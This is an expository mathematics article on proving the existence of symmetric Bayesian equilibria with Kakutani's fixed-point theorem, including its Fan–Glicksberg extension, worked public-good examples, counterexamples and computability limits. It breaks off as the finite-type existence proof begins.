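# Proving that symmetric Bayesian equilibria exist with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem

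## Bayesian games and symmetric equilibrium

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model in which several players make choices that affect one another, and each privately knows something the others do not. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction, where each bidder knows what the object is worth to her but must bid while only guessing what it is worth to her rivals. An equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only her own. When the players are interchangeable, it is natural to look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which they all follow the same rule for choosing an action based on their private knowledge.

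It is not obvious that such an equilibrium exists, and we can write one down only in a few tractable examples. The usual proof is indirect. It maps each strategy to the set of best responses when all other players use that strategy, then applies a fixed-point theorem, usually Kakutani's or a relative, to show that some strategy is a best response to itself.

### Where the model came from

Until the late 1960s, game theory dealt almost entirely with games whose rules and payoffs every player knows. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, attributed this to an infinite regress of beliefs. When two sellers compete on price without knowing each other's costs, seller 1's price depends on what she believes about seller 2's costs, what she thinks he believes about hers, what she thinks he thinks she believes about his, and so on.

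Harsanyi solved this problem by representing everything that a player knows and the others do not as a single variable, whose possible values are the player's "types". He supposed that a lottery draws all the types at once, that everybody knows the odds, and that each player sees only her own type. Ignorance of the rules thereby becomes ignorance of the lottery's outcome, which existing theory could handle. He called the result a Bayesian game. In 1968, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, he showed that the Nash equilibria of the lottery game (the profiles from which no player gains by changing only her own strategy) correspond to the Bayesian equilibria of the original situation, and conversely.

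That correspondence implies that every finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium, because finite games always have Nash equilibria in randomized strategies. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, point out that Harsanyi's existence theorem covers only the finite case, while modeling profits, dates or population shares requires infinitely many types. Some Bayesian games with a continuum of types have no equilibrium.

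### The parts of a Bayesian game

The definition below is that of Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2018), in *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, with slightly different letters. A Bayesian game consists of

- players $i = 1, \dots, n$;
- for each player an action set $A_i$, which is a compact metric space, for instance a finite list of moves or all bids from 0 up to some maximum;
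- for each player a type set $T_i$, the possible contents of her private knowledge;
- a common prior $p$, which is one probability distribution over type profiles $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$;
- for each player a bounded payoff function $u_i(a, t)$, which depends on everybody's actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and possibly on everybody's types.

The last clause matters in an auction of drilling rights, for example, where a rival's geological survey contains information about what the field is worth to me. The subscript $-i$ means "everyone except $i$", and $p_i$ is the marginal distribution of player $i$'s type under $p$.

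Assuming a common prior rules out some Bayesian games. Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*, give an example, simplified here by omitting a component that neither player observes. Two players have real numbers as types, and a player of type $t_i$ believes that the other's type is normally distributed with mean $r t_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, where $r$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. A joint distribution that generates both players' beliefs exists if and only if $\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_2^2$, and it is then normal. Harsanyi established in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that a common prior is essentially unique when it exists.

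A pure strategy is a measurable function $s_i : T_i \to A_i$, which assigns one action to each type. ("Measurable" means regular enough for the averages below to make sense.) A behavioral strategy $\sigma_i$ measurably assigns to each type $t_i$ a probability distribution $\sigma_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$ over actions. A pure strategy is the special case in which each distribution puts all its weight on one action. Some authors instead use distributional strategies, which are joint distributions over a player's types and actions. Choosing between behavioral and distributional strategies makes no difference to whether an equilibrium exists.

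If the players use $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$, player $i$'s expected payoff before anyone learns a type is

$$U_i(\sigma) = \int_T \int_{A_1} \cdots \int_{A_n} u_i(a,t)\, \sigma_n(da_n \mid t_n) \cdots \sigma_1(da_1 \mid t_1)\, p(dt).$$

With finitely many types and actions this is an ordinary weighted sum,

$$U_i(\sigma) = \sum_t p(t) \sum_a u_i(a,t) \prod_j \sigma_j(a_j \mid t_j).$$

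The formula gives a player's expected payoff when types are drawn at random and each player then randomizes independently according to her own type. It is linear in each player's own strategy, so a mixture of two equally good strategies is as good as either. The fixed-point argument uses this fact later.

A strategy $\sigma_i$ is a best response to $\sigma_{-i}$ if $U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge U_i(\nu_i, \sigma_{-i})$ for every strategy $\nu_i$ available to player $i$. A Bayesian equilibrium, also called a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies.

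A small public-good game, which Kojevnikov and Song also use, shows the definitions at work. Two neighbours each decide whether to pay for a lamp that would light both their doors. The lamp is worth 1 to each, one contribution is enough, and neighbour $i$'s private cost of contributing is $t_i$, so with $a_i = 1$ for contributing and $a_i = 0$ for not,

$$u_i(a,t) = \max\{a_1, a_2\} - a_i t_i.$$

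Kojevnikov and Song give the neighbours beliefs that depend on their own costs. Suppose instead, for simplicity, that the two costs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If neighbour 2 contributes whenever her cost is at most $c_2$, she contributes with probability $c_2$. Neighbour 1 then gets $1 - t_1$ for certain by contributing and $c_2$ on average by waiting, so his best response is to contribute when $t_1 \le 1 - c_2$. The same reasoning applies to neighbour 2, so every pair of cutoffs with $c_1 + c_2 = 1$ is an equilibrium. At one extreme, neighbour 1 always contributes and neighbour 2 never does. Only one pair has equal cutoffs, $c_1 = c_2 = 1/2$.

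### Ex ante and interim optimality

The definition above is ex ante: it judges a whole strategy by its average payoff, before the player knows her type. People in auctions do not live at that stage. They know their type and want the best action for it, which is the interim point of view. (At the ex post stage, in the division that *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) uses, all the types are in the open.) Player $i$'s interim payoff from action $a_i$ at type $t_i$ is

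$$V_i(a_i, t_i, \sigma_{-i}) = \int_{T_{-i}} \int_{A_{-i}} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, t)\, \sigma_{-i}(da_{-i} \mid t_{-i})\, p(dt_{-i} \mid t_i),$$

where $p(\cdot \mid t_i)$ is the conditional distribution of the others' types given her own. A profile is an interim equilibrium if, for each player and each type, $\sigma_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$ puts all its weight on actions that maximize $V_i$.

Under a common prior the two criteria nearly coincide, because the ex ante payoff is just the average of interim payoffs:

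$$U_i(\sigma) = \int_{T_i} \int_{A_i} V_i(a_i, t_i, \sigma_{-i})\, \sigma_i(da_i \mid t_i)\, p_i(dt_i).$$

A strategy that maximizes the inner integral at every type also maximizes the whole integral. Conversely, if the set of types at which a player could do better has positive probability, she can raise her average payoff by changing her actions at those types only, so her original strategy was not a best response. She can make this change because her action at one type does not restrict her action at another. With a continuum of types, the improved actions must also form a measurable function of type, and they can be chosen to do so if action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in the player's own action.

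The qualification "nearly" concerns types of probability zero. In the lamp game, if neighbour 1 does not contribute when his cost is exactly 1/4 and otherwise keeps the cutoff 1/2, he gets 1/2 instead of 3/4 at that one type. His average payoff is unchanged, so the profile is still an ex ante equilibrium. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, therefore states the equivalence for almost every type. If there are finitely many types and each has positive probability, there is no such exception. Without a common prior, there is no ex ante stage and no agreed set of negligible types, so Kojevnikov and Song must require optimality at every type.

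Hellman and Levy remark that many theorists regard the ex ante stage as a fiction. Harsanyi was also uneasy about it because, taken literally, it has the player exist for a moment without knowing who she is. He credited Reinhard Selten with an alternative in which each type is a separate player and the lottery decides who takes part. The ex ante stage is still useful for the existence proof because it turns a continuum of maximization problems into one, with a single payoff number for each strategy profile.

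### Symmetric games

"Interchangeable players" needs an exact meaning, and the meaning has to cover types as well as actions. For a permutation $\pi$ of the players and a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, write $x_\pi$ for the list whose $i$-th entry is $x_{\pi(i)}$. Leaving aside the orderings of types and actions that Reny needs for his own theorem, his definition calls a Bayesian game symmetric if, for every permutation $\pi$,

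1. all type sets are the same, $T_1 = \cdots = T_n$;
2. all action sets are the same, $A_1 = \cdots = A_n$;
3. the prior does not change when the players swap types: $p(D) = p(\{t : t_\pi \in D\})$ for every measurable set $D$ of type profiles;
4. payoffs move with the players: $u_i(a_\pi, t_\pi) = u_{\pi(i)}(a, t)$ for every $i$, $a$ and $t$.

Condition 4 requires player $i$ to receive the payoff that player $\pi(i)$ received before the shuffle, because $i$ now holds the action and type that $\pi(i)$ held then. Condition 3 holds when types are independent draws from one distribution, as in *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025). It also allows correlated types. For example, the joint normal prior with equal variances satisfies it.

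The permutation in condition 4 is easy to get backwards. Dasgupta and Maskin did so in a well-known 1986 paper on discontinuous games, where they required $u_i(a) = u_{\pi(i)}(a_\pi)$. This is harmless with two players, since swapping them twice changes nothing. With three, it fails even for a very simple symmetric game in which each player's payoff is her own action. If $\pi(1) = 2$, $\pi(2) = 3$ and $\pi(3) = 1$, the condition for player 1 becomes $a_1 = a_3$, which need not hold. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) shows that with three or more players, the faulty condition is equivalent to a much stronger property, full anonymity, under which all players get the same payoff as one another in every outcome.

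A symmetric equilibrium is an equilibrium $(\sigma, \dots, \sigma)$ in which every player uses the same strategy. Players can still take different actions, because the lottery can give them different types. In the lamp game's symmetric equilibrium, one neighbour often pays while the other does not.

Symmetry also lets us replace the $n$ functions $U_i$ with a single function $U(\sigma', \sigma)$, the expected payoff of any player who uses $\sigma'$ while all the others use $\sigma$. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) uses this notation and extends the idea to games with roles, such as buyer and seller, in which players with the same role are interchangeable.

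### Why modellers look for symmetric equilibria

Part of the reason is that asymmetric equilibria require coordination that identical players may be unable to achieve. In the lamp game, each neighbour's favourite equilibrium is the one in which the other always pays. If each plays their part in their own favourite, nobody pays and both get 0. The cutoff 1/2 gives each an expected payoff of 5/8 without requiring them to agree on who takes which role.

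Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, make the same point with the game of chicken, where both players get their worst outcome if each pursues their favourite asymmetric equilibrium. They also warn against treating symmetry as good in itself, and the lamp game supports this warning. When one neighbour always pays, the payer averages 1/2 and the other gets 1, for a total of 3/2, compared with 5/4 under the symmetric rule. Neighbours who can talk or take turns therefore have good reason to abandon the symmetric equilibrium.

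Looking for a symmetric equilibrium also means finding only one strategy instead of $n$. For example, *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) considers only symmetric equilibria in pure strategies with two actions, participate or stay out, so an equilibrium is determined by the set of signals after which a player participates. But Tewolde and colleagues recall an old result that finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game is, in general, no easier than finding some equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game.

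### The plan of the proof

In the lamp game, the best response to the cutoff $c$ is the cutoff $1 - c$, so the symmetric equilibrium is $c = 1/2$, where the two are equal. Repeated best responses may not reach it. Starting from 0.3, for example, they alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. A fixed-point theorem shows that the equilibrium exists without finding it. Reny sketches the argument for symmetric games in a footnote, and in outline it is as follows.

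1. Choose a set $S$ of strategies for one player, with a notion of convergence that makes $S$ compact.
2. Define the symmetric best-response correspondence $B$, which sends each $\sigma$ in $S$ to the set $B(\sigma)$ of all strategies $\sigma'$ in $S$ that maximize $U(\sigma', \sigma)$.
3. Check the hypotheses of a fixed-point theorem: for Kakutani's, that $S$ is convex, that each $B(\sigma)$ is nonempty and convex, and that $B$ is upper hemicontinuous, a form of continuity for set-valued maps.
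4. Take a fixed point, a strategy $\sigma^*$ that belongs to $B(\sigma^*)$: player 1 cannot improve on $\sigma^*$ when everyone else plays it, by symmetry neither can anyone else, and so $(\sigma^*, \dots, \sigma^*)$ is a symmetric equilibrium.

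## Kakutani's theorem and its extension to infinite dimensions

The proof depends on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps, which generalizes Brouwer's theorem for ordinary functions. Around 1910, L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function $f$ from a closed simplex into itself has a fixed point, a point $x$ with $f(x) = x$. A simplex is a segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron or the corresponding figure in a higher dimension. The theorem also holds for every nonempty compact convex set in a Euclidean space. In a Euclidean space, "compact" means closed and bounded. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points.

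On the segment $[0,1]$ the proof is short. Since $f(0) \ge 0$ and $f(1) \le 1$, the continuous function $f(x) - x$ is at least zero at $x = 0$ and at most zero at $x = 1$, so it equals zero somewhere on the segment. Higher dimensions require a longer proof.

Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly to games because a player may have many best responses. Suppose that in the lamp game both neighbours have a cost of exactly 1/2, and both know it. If neighbour 2 contributes with probability $q$, neighbour 1 gets 1/2 by contributing and $q$ on average by waiting. Writing a strategy as a probability of contributing, his set of best responses is

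$$B(q) = \begin{cases} \{1\} & \text{if } q < 1/2, \\ [0,1] & \text{if } q = 1/2, \\ \{0\} & \text{if } q > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

No continuous function selects one best response for each $q$, since the selection would have to jump from 1 to 0. A symmetric equilibrium still exists, because 1/2 belongs to $B(1/2)$.

### The theorem

Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Brouwer's result to maps of this kind. A correspondence $F$ from $X$ to $Y$ assigns to each point $x$ of $X$ a subset $F(x)$ of $Y$, and its graph is the set of pairs $(x,y)$ with $y \in F(x)$. In modern wording, the theorem is:

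> Let $S$ be a nonempty compact convex subset of a Euclidean space, and let $F$ be a correspondence from $S$ to $S$ with nonempty convex values and a closed graph. Then some $x^*$ in $S$ satisfies $x^* \in F(x^*)$.

If every $F(x)$ is a single point, this is Brouwer's theorem. Kakutani used his theorem to give simpler proofs of two results of John von Neumann, including the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games. Nine years later, Nash applied Kakutani's theorem to finite games with any number of players.

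### Closed graph and upper hemicontinuity

A correspondence $F$ has a closed graph if $y \in F(x)$ whenever $x_k \to x$, $y_k \to y$ and $y_k \in F(x_k)$ for every $k$. When $F(x)$ is the set of best responses to $x$, this means that any limit of best responses to the $x_k$ is a best response to $x$.

Many textbooks state Kakutani's theorem with a different condition, upper hemicontinuity. A correspondence $F$ is upper hemicontinuous at $p$ if, for every open set $V$ that contains $F(p)$, the set $F(x)$ also lies in $V$ for all $x$ close enough to $p$. The value at $p$ may therefore be much larger than the values nearby, but not much smaller. *Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria* (Wilkins, 2024) illustrates this with two correspondences on the real line that both equal $[1,2]$ just to the left of zero and $[0,3]$ just to the right. The one that equals $[0,3]$ at zero is upper hemicontinuous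 there. The one that equals $[1,2]$ at zero is not, because the open interval $(1/2, 5/2)$ contains $[1,2]$ but not $[0,3]$.

The two conditions agree when $F$ has closed values and its range $Y$ is compact. The proof has two halves.

Suppose first that $F$ is upper hemicontinuous with closed values, and take a pair $(p,q)$ outside the graph. Since $F(p)$ is closed and does not contain $q$, every point of $F(p)$ is more than some $\delta > 0$ away from $q$. The points of $Y$ more than $\delta$ away from $q$ form an open set containing $F(p)$, so by upper hemicontinuity it also contains $F(x)$ for all $x$ near $p$. Hence no pair $(x,y)$ with $x$ near $p$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $q$ belongs to the graph, and no sequence in the graph can converge to $(p,q)$. This half needs closed values but not compactness. Lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin give the counterexample $F(x) = (-1,1)$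 for every $x$, which is upper hemicontinuous as a correspondence into the real line although its graph is not closed.

Now suppose that the graph is closed and $Y$ is compact. If $F$ were not upper hemicontinuous at $p$, there would be an open set $V$ containing $F(p)$, a sequence $x_k \to p$, and points $y_k \in F(x_k)$ outside $V$. By compactness, a subsequence of the $y_k$ converges to some $y$, which is also outside $V$ because the complement of an open set is closed. But $y \in F(p) \subseteq V$ because the graph is closed, a contradiction.

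If the range is not compact, a closed graph does not guarantee upper hemicontinuity. Let $F(x) = \{1/x\}$ for $x > 0$ and $F(0) = \{0\}$, with values in the real line. The graph is closed because $1/x$ tends to infinity as $x$ approaches zero, so the graph is not missing any limit points. Yet the open interval $(-1,1)$ contains $F(0)$ but no $F(x)$ with $0 < x < 1$, so $F$ is not upper hemicontinuous at zero. In the existence proof the range is the strategy set, so once that set is compact we may check whichever condition is easier, usually the closed graph.

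The older term "upper semi-continuous" has several meanings. Kakutani used it for the closed-graph condition, whereas *Hartman–Stampacchia theorems, Gale–Nikaidô–Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems* (Gourdel, Le Van and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the condition with open sets. Both conditions differ from upper semicontinuity of a real-valued function, which allows the function to jump up at a point but not down. For example, the function $f$ that equals 1 at zero and 0 elsewhere is upper semicontinuous in that sense. But the correspondence $x \mapsto \{f(x)\}$ is not upper hemicontinuous, since Wilkins proves that a single-valued correspondence is upper hemicontinuous exactly when the function is continuous. The difference matters in games with discontinuous payoffs, where a payoff function may be upper semicontinuous while the best-response correspondence does not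 have a closed graph.

### Kakutani's proof

Kakutani approximated the correspondence by continuous functions, applied Brouwer's theorem to each, and passed to a limit. He began with the case where $S$ is an $r$-dimensional simplex.

1. For each $k$, take the $k$-th barycentric subdivision of $S$, which cuts it into small simplices whose size shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.
2. At each vertex $v$ of the subdivision, pick any point of $F(v)$ and call it $f_k(v)$. Extend $f_k$ linearly across each small simplex. The result is a continuous function from $S$ to $S$, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point $x_k$.
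3. Let $v_k^0, \dots, v_k^r$ be the vertices of a small simplex that contains $x_k$. Then $x_k = \sum_i \lambda_k^i v_k^i$ with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Write $y_k^i = f_k(v_k^i)$, which belongs to $F(v_k^i)$. Because $f_k$ is linear on the small simplex and fixes $x_k$,
$$x_k = f_k(x_k) = \sum_{i=0}^r \lambda_k^i\, y_k^i.$$
4. By compactness, choose a subsequence along which $x_k$ converges to some $x^*$, each weight $\lambda_k^i$ to some $\lambda^i$, and each $y_k^i$ to some $y^i$. The small simplices shrink, so their vertices $v_k^i$ converge to $x^*$ too.
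5. Each $y_k^i$ belongs to $F(v_k^i)$, so the closed graph gives $y^i \in F(x^*)$ for every $i$. Taking limits in the displayed equation gives $x^* = \sum_i \lambda^i y^i$, a weighted average of points of $F(x^*)$. Since $F(x^*)$ is convex, it contains $x^*$.

We can illustrate these steps with the lamp example, where $S = [0,1]$ and the $k$-th subdivision cuts it into $2^k$ equal pieces. If we pick the value 0 at the vertex 1/2, then $f_k$ equals 1 up to $1/2 - 2^{-k}$, falls linearly to 0 at 1/2 and stays there. Its fixed point is $x_k = 2^{k-1}/(2^k + 1)$. The first three fixed points are 1/3, 2/5 and 4/9, and the sequence converges to 1/2. The values at the two vertices around $x_k$ are 1 and 0. Both belong to $B(1/2)$, and their limiting weights are equal, so 1/2 is also in $B(1/2)$ by convexity.

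Kakutani extended the theorem from a simplex to an arbitrary compact convex set $S$ by enclosing $S$ in a larger simplex $S'$. He took a continuous map $\psi$ from $S'$ to $S$ that fixes every point of $S$, such as the map sending each point to the nearest point of $S$. The correspondence $x \mapsto F(\psi(x))$ on $S'$ satisfies the theorem's hypotheses, so some $x$ belongs to $F(\psi(x))$. That set lies inside $S$, so $x$ is in $S$. Then $\psi(x) = x$, and therefore $x \in F(x)$.

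The theorem can also be proved in other ways. Gourdel and colleagues start from the Hartman–Stampacchia theorem, which says that if $g$ is a continuous function from a compact convex set $K$ into the surrounding Euclidean space, then $K$ contains a point $u$ such that $\langle v - u,\, g(u) \rangle \le 0$ for every $v$ in $K$. Geometrically, no move from $u$ within $K$ makes an acute angle with the direction $g(u)$. Brouwer's theorem follows by setting $g(x) = f(x) - x$ and $v = f(u)$. The inequality then becomes $\lVert f(u) - u \rVert^2 \le 0$, so $f(u) = u$. The economist Gérard Debreu had hoped for a proof that markets have equilibrium prices that didn't use a fixed-point argument, and Gourdel and colleagues present their work as an answer. But they also derive the Hartman–Stampacchia theorem from Brouwer's, so their proof does not rest on a weaker principle. *Combinatorial Proof of Kakutani's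 Fixed Point Theorem* (2018) avoids both Brouwer's theorem and the approximating functions.

### What goes wrong without each hypothesis

A continuous function from a convex set to itself may have no fixed point if the set is not compact. The function $f(x) = x/2$ maps the half-open interval $(0,1]$ into itself, but its only possible fixed point is 0, which is not in the interval because the interval is not closed. The function $f(x) = x + 1$ maps the half-line $[0,\infty)$, which is closed but unbounded, into itself and has no fixed point.

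A quarter turn of a circle also moves every point. The circle is compact and the rotation is continuous, but the circle is not convex, since it does not contain the chords between its points. On the full disc, the same rotation fixes the centre. Kiruta's entry *Kakutani theorem* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* omits the requirement that the domain be convex, and the rotated circle is a counterexample to that version of the theorem.

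Kakutani's theorem requires convex values and a closed graph, and changing the lamp correspondence at a single point shows why convexity is needed. Let $F(x) = \{1\}$ for $x < 1/2$, $F(x) = \{0\}$ for $x > 1/2$, and $F(1/2) = \{0,1\}$. The graph is closed, but there is no fixed point, because 1/2 is neither 0 nor 1. Kakutani's construction still produces points $x_k$ that converge to 1/2, and the closed graph still puts both 0 and 1 in $F(1/2)$. Only the last step fails, because it requires the average of 0 and 1 to belong to $F(1/2)$. This $F$ describes a neighbour who is not allowed to randomize, which is why the general existence theorem is about randomized strategies.

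If we set $F(1/2) = \{1\}$ instead, every value is a single point and hence convex, but there is still no fixed point. The values just to the right of 1/2 are 0, so $(1/2, 0)$ is a limit of points of the graph but is not in the graph. The approximating functions now have fixed points $2/3, 3/5, 5/9, \dots$, which approach 1/2 from above. The proof fails at an earlier step here, because the limiting value 0 is not in $F(1/2)$. In a game, a missing limit point like this can occur when payoffs jump, as when a tiny increase in a bid turns a loss into a win.

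Finally, the values must be nonempty. The correspondence with $F(x) = \varnothing$ everywhere has a closed graph and, trivially, convex values, but no fixed point. For best responses, this means that a maximum must exist.

None of the hypotheses is necessary for a particular correspondence to have a fixed point, and some can be weakened without invalidating the theorem. For example, the Eilenberg–Montgomery theorem of 1946 replaces convexity with a weaker topological condition.

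### Infinite-dimensional strategy sets

With finitely many types and actions, a strategy is a finite list of probabilities, and so a point in a Euclidean space. If there is a continuum of types, however, a strategy is a function of type and the strategy set is usually infinite-dimensional, so Kakutani's theorem, which is stated for subsets of Euclidean space, does not apply directly.

Closed and bounded sets need not be compact in infinite dimensions, and without compactness even Brouwer's theorem fails. Take the infinite sequences $x = (x_1, x_2, \dots)$ with $\lVert x \rVert^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \cdots \le 1$, and let

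$$f(x) = \left(\sqrt{1 - \lVert x \rVert^2},\; x_1,\; x_2,\; \dots\right).$$

This function is continuous, and it maps the ball into itself because $\lVert f(x) \rVert = 1$ for every $x$. A fixed point would therefore have norm 1, so its first coordinate would be 0. Each later coordinate of $f(x)$ is the preceding coordinate of $x$, so all the fixed point's other coordinates would also be 0, which contradicts its having norm 1.

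The remedy is to choose a topology, meaning a notion of which points are near one another, in which the strategy set is compact. Such a topology often does not come from a norm, so the theorem has to cover more general spaces. A topological vector space is a vector space with a topology that makes addition and multiplication by numbers continuous. It is Hausdorff if any two distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods, so that limits are unique, and it is locally convex if every neighbourhood of zero contains a convex one. Normed spaces are locally convex, and so are the usual spaces of measures in which measures converge when the average of every continuous function converges.

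Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg each published the extension in 1952:

> Let $S$ be a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space. Let $F$ be a correspondence from $S$ to $S$ with nonempty convex values and a closed graph. Then some $x^*$ in $S$ satisfies $x^* \in F(x^*)$.

This version differs from Kakutani's only in the space. For single-valued maps, Andrey Tychonoff had proved the corresponding result in the 1930s. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, describes his proof as the exact analogue of one by Bohnenblust and Karlin. His proof replaces $S$ with a finite-dimensional piece of $S$, which introduces a small error, and then shrinks the error.

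We measure the error with a closed convex neighbourhood $V$ of zero that is symmetric, meaning that $-v$ belongs to $V$ whenever $v$ does. Two points are "within $V$" of each other if their difference belongs to $V$. Because $S$ is compact, it contains finitely many points $s_1, \dots, s_m$ such that every point of $S$ is within $V$ of at least one of them. Let $S_V$ be the set of all weighted averages of $s_1, \dots, s_m$. This set is compact and convex, lies in a finite-dimensional space, and is contained in $S$ because $S$ is convex.

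The original correspondence may send points of $S_V$ to sets that miss $S_V$ entirely. Glicksberg therefore thickened the values by $V$ and kept the part inside $S_V$:

$$F_V(x) = \bigl(F(x) + V\bigr) \cap S_V \qquad \text{for } x \in S_V.$$

Kakutani's theorem applies to $F_V$, for the following reasons.

- The values are nonempty. Any $y$ in $F(x)$ is within $V$ of some $s_i$, and by symmetry that $s_i$ belongs to $F(x) + V$.
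- They are convex, because $F(x)$, $V$ and $S_V$ are all convex. This is where the proof uses local convexity.
- The graph is closed. Suppose $x_k \to x$ and $y_k \to y$, where $y_k = z_k + v_k$ with $z_k \in F(x_k)$ and $v_k \in V$. Since $S$ is compact, the points $z_k$ have a cluster point $z$, a point to which they return arbitrarily closely again and again. The closed graph of $F$ puts $z$ in $F(x)$. The difference $y - z$ is a cluster point of the $v_k$, so it belongs to the closed set $V$, and hence $y \in F(x) + V$. It also belongs to $S_V$, which is closed.

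So for each $V$ there is a point $x_V$ in $F_V(x_V)$. By the definition of $F_V$, there is a point $z_V$ in $F(x_V)$ such that $x_V - z_V$ belongs to $V$, so $x_V$ is a fixed point of $F$ up to an error in $V$.

Because $S$ is compact, the points $x_V$ have a cluster point $x^*$ as $V$ shrinks to zero. We can therefore choose ever smaller neighbourhoods along which $x_V$ converges to $x^*$, and $z_V$ also converges to $x^*$ because the difference between them vanishes. Since each $z_V$ belongs to $F(x_V)$, the closed graph gives $x^* \in F(x^*)$. Ordinary sequences are enough if a metric describes the topology on $S$. In general, there may be no sequence of neighbourhoods that shrinks to zero, so Glicksberg used nets, which are generalized sequences indexed here by the neighbourhoods.

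Glicksberg applied the theorem to games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs. A randomized strategy in such a game is a probability measure on the player's action set, and the set of these measures is convex and compact in the locally convex topology just mentioned. Expected payoffs are continuous in that topology, so the best-response correspondence has a closed graph and an equilibrium exists. For a Bayesian game with a continuum of types, the proof needs an analogous topology on randomized strategies that depend on type, and continuity of payoffs is harder to obtain.

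Whether the theorem needs local convexity is a much older question. Juliusz Schauder published a fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces in 1930, but *90+ years of the Scottish Book* (2026) notes that his proof worked only for Banach spaces, which are complete normed spaces. He later asked whether the theorem holds in general topological vector spaces, recording the question in the Scottish Book, a notebook of problems that mathematicians kept in Lwów. Robert Cauty and, separately, Ennassik and Taoudi announced positive answers for single-valued maps, but *A new complete proof of the random Brouwer fixed point theorem* (2025) reports an argument by Yu that the problem remained open. The 2026 history likewise does not treat Cauty's proof as generally accepted. The dispute does not affect the usual strategy spaces of Bayesian games, which are locally convex.

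### Why the proofs do not locate a fixed point

Kakutani's proof uses Brouwer's theorem to obtain an exact fixed point $x_k$ of each $f_k$, then passes to a convergent subsequence. Neither step can be computed in general. Compactness guarantees that a convergent subsequence exists, but it gives no rule for choosing its terms and no bound on the distance from $x_k$ to the limit. Glicksberg's proof adds another such step when it takes a cluster point of the $x_V$.

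A cleverer proof could not remove the difficulty, which already appears for functions on $[0,1]$. For a number $a$ between $-1/3$ and $1/3$, let

$$f_a(x) = a + \min\{\max\{x,\, 1/3\},\, 2/3\}.$$

If $a$ is positive, the only fixed point is $2/3 + a$. If $a$ is negative, it is $1/3 + a$. If $a = 0$, every point from 1/3 to 2/3 is fixed. Suppose a program reads increasingly accurate decimal approximations to $a$ and must output a number within 1/10 of a fixed point. When $a = 0$, the program must produce its output after reading finitely many approximations, which are also consistent with some tiny positive $a$ and some tiny negative $a$. The output would have to be above 0.56 in the positive case and below 0.44 in the negative case, so no output is correct in both.

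In *Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics*, Hendtlass (2016) identified exactly how much nonconstructive reasoning the theorem needs. He worked in Errett Bishop's constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists must contain a method for finding it. He showed that, in this setting, the theorem is equivalent to the principle that in any sequence of zeros and ones with at most one 1, either all the even-numbered terms are 0 or all the odd-numbered terms are 0. The principle has no constructive proof, because someone who has read a million zeros still cannot tell which alternative to assert. Since Kakutani's theorem implies this principle, every proof of the theorem must use nonconstructive reasoning somewhere.

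In two dimensions, a computable function can have no computable fixed point. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, explains Baigger's example, a continuous function from the square to itself that a computer can evaluate to any accuracy. Every fixed point of this function has at least one coordinate that no program can approximate to arbitrary accuracy. Baigger listed small rectangles that cover all the computable points of the square but not the whole square. He then built the function in stages so that it moves every point in the covered region, with the targets of the motion converging to a point that is not computable. The construction has to turn the direction of motion gradually, which is impossible on a line. On $[0,1]$, every computable function has a computable fixed point, although the example of $f_a$ shows that no single method finds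 one for all functions.

Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012) showed in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* that finding a Brouwer fixed point in a given dimension is computably equivalent to finding a point in a nonempty connected closed subset of the cube of that dimension, given only information about which points lie outside the subset. In dimension two and above, both problems are as hard as finding an infinite path through an arbitrary infinite binary tree.

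An approximate fixed point of a correspondence can mean a point close to a true fixed point or a point close to its own set of values. In the lamp example, $x_3 = 4/9$ is close to the true fixed point 1/2, but the only best response to 4/9 is 1, so the distance from $x_3$ to $B(x_3)$ is 5/9. The corresponding distance stays above 1/2 for every $k$. Hendtlass warns against assuming that Kakutani's functions $f_k$ lead to points close to their own values, and his constructive version of the theorem needs an additional uniformity condition on the correspondence. The loss in payoff is small in this example, however. A neighbour who contributes with probability 4/9 when the other does the same gets only 5/162 less than the best he could get, and this loss shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

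## The existence proof with finitely many types and actions

If a symmetric Bayesian game has finitely many types and actions, a strategy is a finite table of probabilities, so Kakutani's theorem for Euclidean spaces is enough to prove the following:

> Every symmetric Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions has a symmetric equilibrium in behavioral strategies.

A small game illustrates each step. Two players each choose whether to do a job, which is worth 1 to each of them if at least one does it. Each player's private cost of doing it is 0.2 or 0.4, with equal probability and independently of the other's cost. The payoffs are those of the lamp game, with acting in place of contributing. *Game theory lecture 6* (2006) also uses these payoffs, but with a continuum of possible costs. With only two costs, we can write out the whole best-response correspondence.

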